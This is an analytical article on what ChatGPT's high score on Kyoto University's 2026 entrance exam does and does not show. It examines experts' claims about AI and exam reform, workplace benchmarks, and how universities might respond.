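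We don't know what the top applicants would have scored without a time limit. The top law applicant lost about 150 points and finished 36 behind ChatGPT, so they would have needed to recover 24% of the lost points to match it. The top applicant in medicine would have needed to recover 44%. Extra time could plausibly have closed the gap in law, but that seems much less likely in medicine.

These differences matter when judging whether ChatGPT is "better" than the applicants, but they matter much less to someone who only wants a correct answer.

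### Is ChatGPT like a calculator?

Satoshi Kurihara, a professor at Keio University and head of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, told Kyodo News that people and AI should not compete on the same playing field, because AI is so good at absorbing existing data. He compared ChatGPT's high marks to a calculator's speed and accuracy, and said it was time to rethink exams that focus on retaining knowledge and calculating.

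Kurihara is not new to this subject. According to the magazine Friday, he has written a book called *What AI Cannot Do*.

His description fits the mostly multiple-choice Common Test better than it fits Kyoto's own papers. ChatGPT also earned a higher percentage of the marks on the Common Test, as one would expect if AI were mainly good at recall.

The results in individual subjects fit much less well. ChatGPT got full marks in mathematics, where Kyoto's examiners try to avoid questions that applicants could answer with a memorised method. A calculator can check that 3⁶ + 6⁴ = 2025, but it can't work out that remainders after dividing by 3 are useful, or prove that no smaller number works.

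Kurihara could reply that what counts as a memorised method depends on how much one can memorise. For example, the reaction in the acetal problem on Kyoto's chemistry paper was probably new to most applicants, but acetals are standard material in university chemistry courses, so GPT-5.2's training data almost certainly included many examples of them. The same problem could therefore require reasoning from an 18-year-old but mostly recall from a model.

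This reply is harder to apply to mathematics, where a model may have seen thousands of similar proofs but still has to choose the right ideas and combine them into a proof without gaps. Students also practise on past papers, and Kyoto doesn't regard their answers as mere recall.

The world history result also counts against Kurihara's criticism of exams. The markers thought ChatGPT had the knowledge, so it should have done well if the history exam had mainly tested retention.

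Even if the calculator comparison were right, it would not show that the exam needs to change. Calculators have been faster than people at arithmetic for decades, and Kyoto bans them. To show that the exam needs to change, Kurihara needs a separate argument that the skills it tests are no longer worth teaching or measuring.

He also said that humans are still better at creating new value. The Kyoto results are not evidence for or against this claim, because the examiners write questions they already know how to answer.

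### Would an exam that tests thinking be different?

Some of this debate predates the Kyoto test. In May 2023 Andreas Schleicher, head of education at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, predicted in Tokyo that AI would eventually solve most university entrance questions. *教育、入学試験の根本的見直しを OECD局長 AI対応で提言* (2023) reports that he criticised schools for concentrating on knowledge and answers, and said entrance exams should test thinking instead.

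His prediction has held up well, but his remedy would not keep AI from getting high marks. Kyoto says it already assesses thinking and expression, and ChatGPT still beat every admitted applicant. Testing thinking more may be worthwhile for other reasons, such as encouraging schools to teach it.

It isn't necessary, either, because an entrance exam ranks applicants against one another, and ChatGPT's total did not take a place from anyone. The ranking becomes unreliable only if some applicants secretly use AI. That happened in South Korea, where the top scorer in the 2026 national exam for tax accountants confessed to using generative AI (The Straits Times, *Top scorer on South Korean tax exam confesses to cheating with AI*, 2026). His marks, which had seemed implausibly high, did not show what he could do himself.

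Noriko Arai, who led the Todai Robot Project, has argued for testing knowledge precisely because people will use AI. She made the case in *生成AIの教育に及ぼす影響について* (2024), a set of slides on the education ministry's website that includes ChatGPT's answer to a question from the University of Tokyo's 2022 exam. A marker gave the answer zero, and every century in it was wrong. For instance, it had Babur conquering Turkestan in the thirteenth century, when he conquered northern India in the sixteenth.

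Arai argued that such an answer looks fine to most readers, and that to notice the mistakes, a person has to read well, know how to check facts and have expertise in the subject. Someone who had never learned history because ChatGPT could supply it would be unable to tell when it was wrong.

The example no longer reflects the mistakes ChatGPT makes, since the markers in 2026 complained about its reasoning rather than its facts. But the argument still holds, because a reader needs to know quite a lot about history to see that a list of true statements doesn't explain why something happened.

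### What should companies conclude?

Satoshi Endo, the head of LifePrompt, told Kyodo News that AI was developing so fast that companies should adopt it while thinking about how they will operate in 10 to 20 years.

The exam results support the claim about speed, but they are weaker evidence about office work. An exam question comes with the information needed to answer it, apart from general knowledge, and the examiners know what a good answer looks like. An employee often has to find out what the problem is, ask colleagues for missing information and deal with the consequences of mistakes.

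Tests based on actual work are a better guide for a company. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking matched or beat professionals in 70.9% of comparisons on GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations. It solved 55.6% of the problems in SWE-Bench Pro, which tests programming on large software projects. But GDPval's tasks are what OpenAI calls "well-specified", so they leave out much of the work of deciding what to do.

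Judging by these numbers, the model seems to have already been useful in many jobs, which supports Endo's advice to plan for AI. But a company shouldn't treat it like a new employee with a brilliant exam record, because a model with full marks in Kyoto mathematics still failed more than four in ten of the programming problems.

The Asia Business Daily's programme drew much broader conclusions than Endo did. It linked the Tokyo result to threats to graduate jobs and to calls for schools to teach entrepreneurship and investment instead of rote learning. It also cited experts who expected nearly perfect exam scores within two years. That forecast is plausible, but one exam result can't show what will happen to graduate employment, which depends on costs, demand and how employers reorganise work.

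### Have universities and schools responded?

The programme referred to "shockwaves" in Japanese education but did not name a university, school or official who had changed anything. Kyodo News quotes Kurihara and Endo, but no one from Kyoto University or the education ministry. The Kawai Juku teachers' published comments cover the quality of the answers but not the future of the exam.

In May 2026 a Japanese company turned Japan Forward's article on the results into a discussion sheet for people learning English. The sheet includes a question about whether entrance exams or the application process need to change.

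A major reform prompted by the April results would be unlikely to take effect before the 2028 or 2029 exam, because Japanese universities normally give about two years' notice of changes that would greatly affect how applicants prepare. Kyoto published its 2026 rules in December 2025, four months before LifePrompt's announcement, so its ban on devices and its emphasis on reasoning were not responses to this test.

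Kyoto allotted 2,614 of its 2,844 places in 2026, or 92%, to general selection, which includes the February papers. Most of the rest were for a route that uses school records, essays and interviews instead.

Expanding that route to rely less on the kind of questions ChatGPT answers well could easily make the problem worse. Many of those applicants submit a study plan, which they write without supervision and could ask ChatGPT to draft. The February papers are much harder to cheat on, because applicants write them by hand in front of supervisors, who check their faces against their photographs. An interview or a supervised essay would be a better addition than more paperwork.

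### What the score means for a student and for a model

Kyoto University says its entrance exam assesses applicants' ability to learn, including how they use knowledge, think and express themselves. The university uses their answers to judge who will do well in its courses.

A high total is reasonable evidence that an 18-year-old student could complete a law or medical degree. The student had only a few years of secondary school to learn the material, had to understand it well enough to use it on new questions, and probably worked hard for a long time.

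The Faculty of Law draws even broader conclusions. It says that general selection assesses all six qualities it wants in applicants, including a sense of ethics and responsibility and a willingness to think through problems that don't yet have answers. A mathematics paper can't measure responsibility directly, and even a human applicant's score is only weakly linked to it. There is no reason to think that ChatGPT's 771 points indicate anything about its sense of responsibility.

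ChatGPT's score also does not show how it would learn at university. GPT-5.2 can use notes or earlier messages, but its underlying model does not change when it answers a question, so a semester of lectures would not change it the way it would change a student. LifePrompt tested a different model each year, so the improvement since 2024 is not like one student's progress either.

A total is also less informative about a model than about a person. A person who does brilliantly in one subject is usually at least competent in the others, so a university can infer a good deal from the total. ChatGPT's marks ranged from perfect to very poor, so someone deciding whether to rely on it needs the mark for each subject, and most of those marks are missing for Kyoto.

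The marks measure how well GPT-5.2 answers particular kinds of question. A student preparing for Kyoto could reasonably use it to check a mathematics proof or a chemistry calculation, but would do better to ask a teacher about a history essay.
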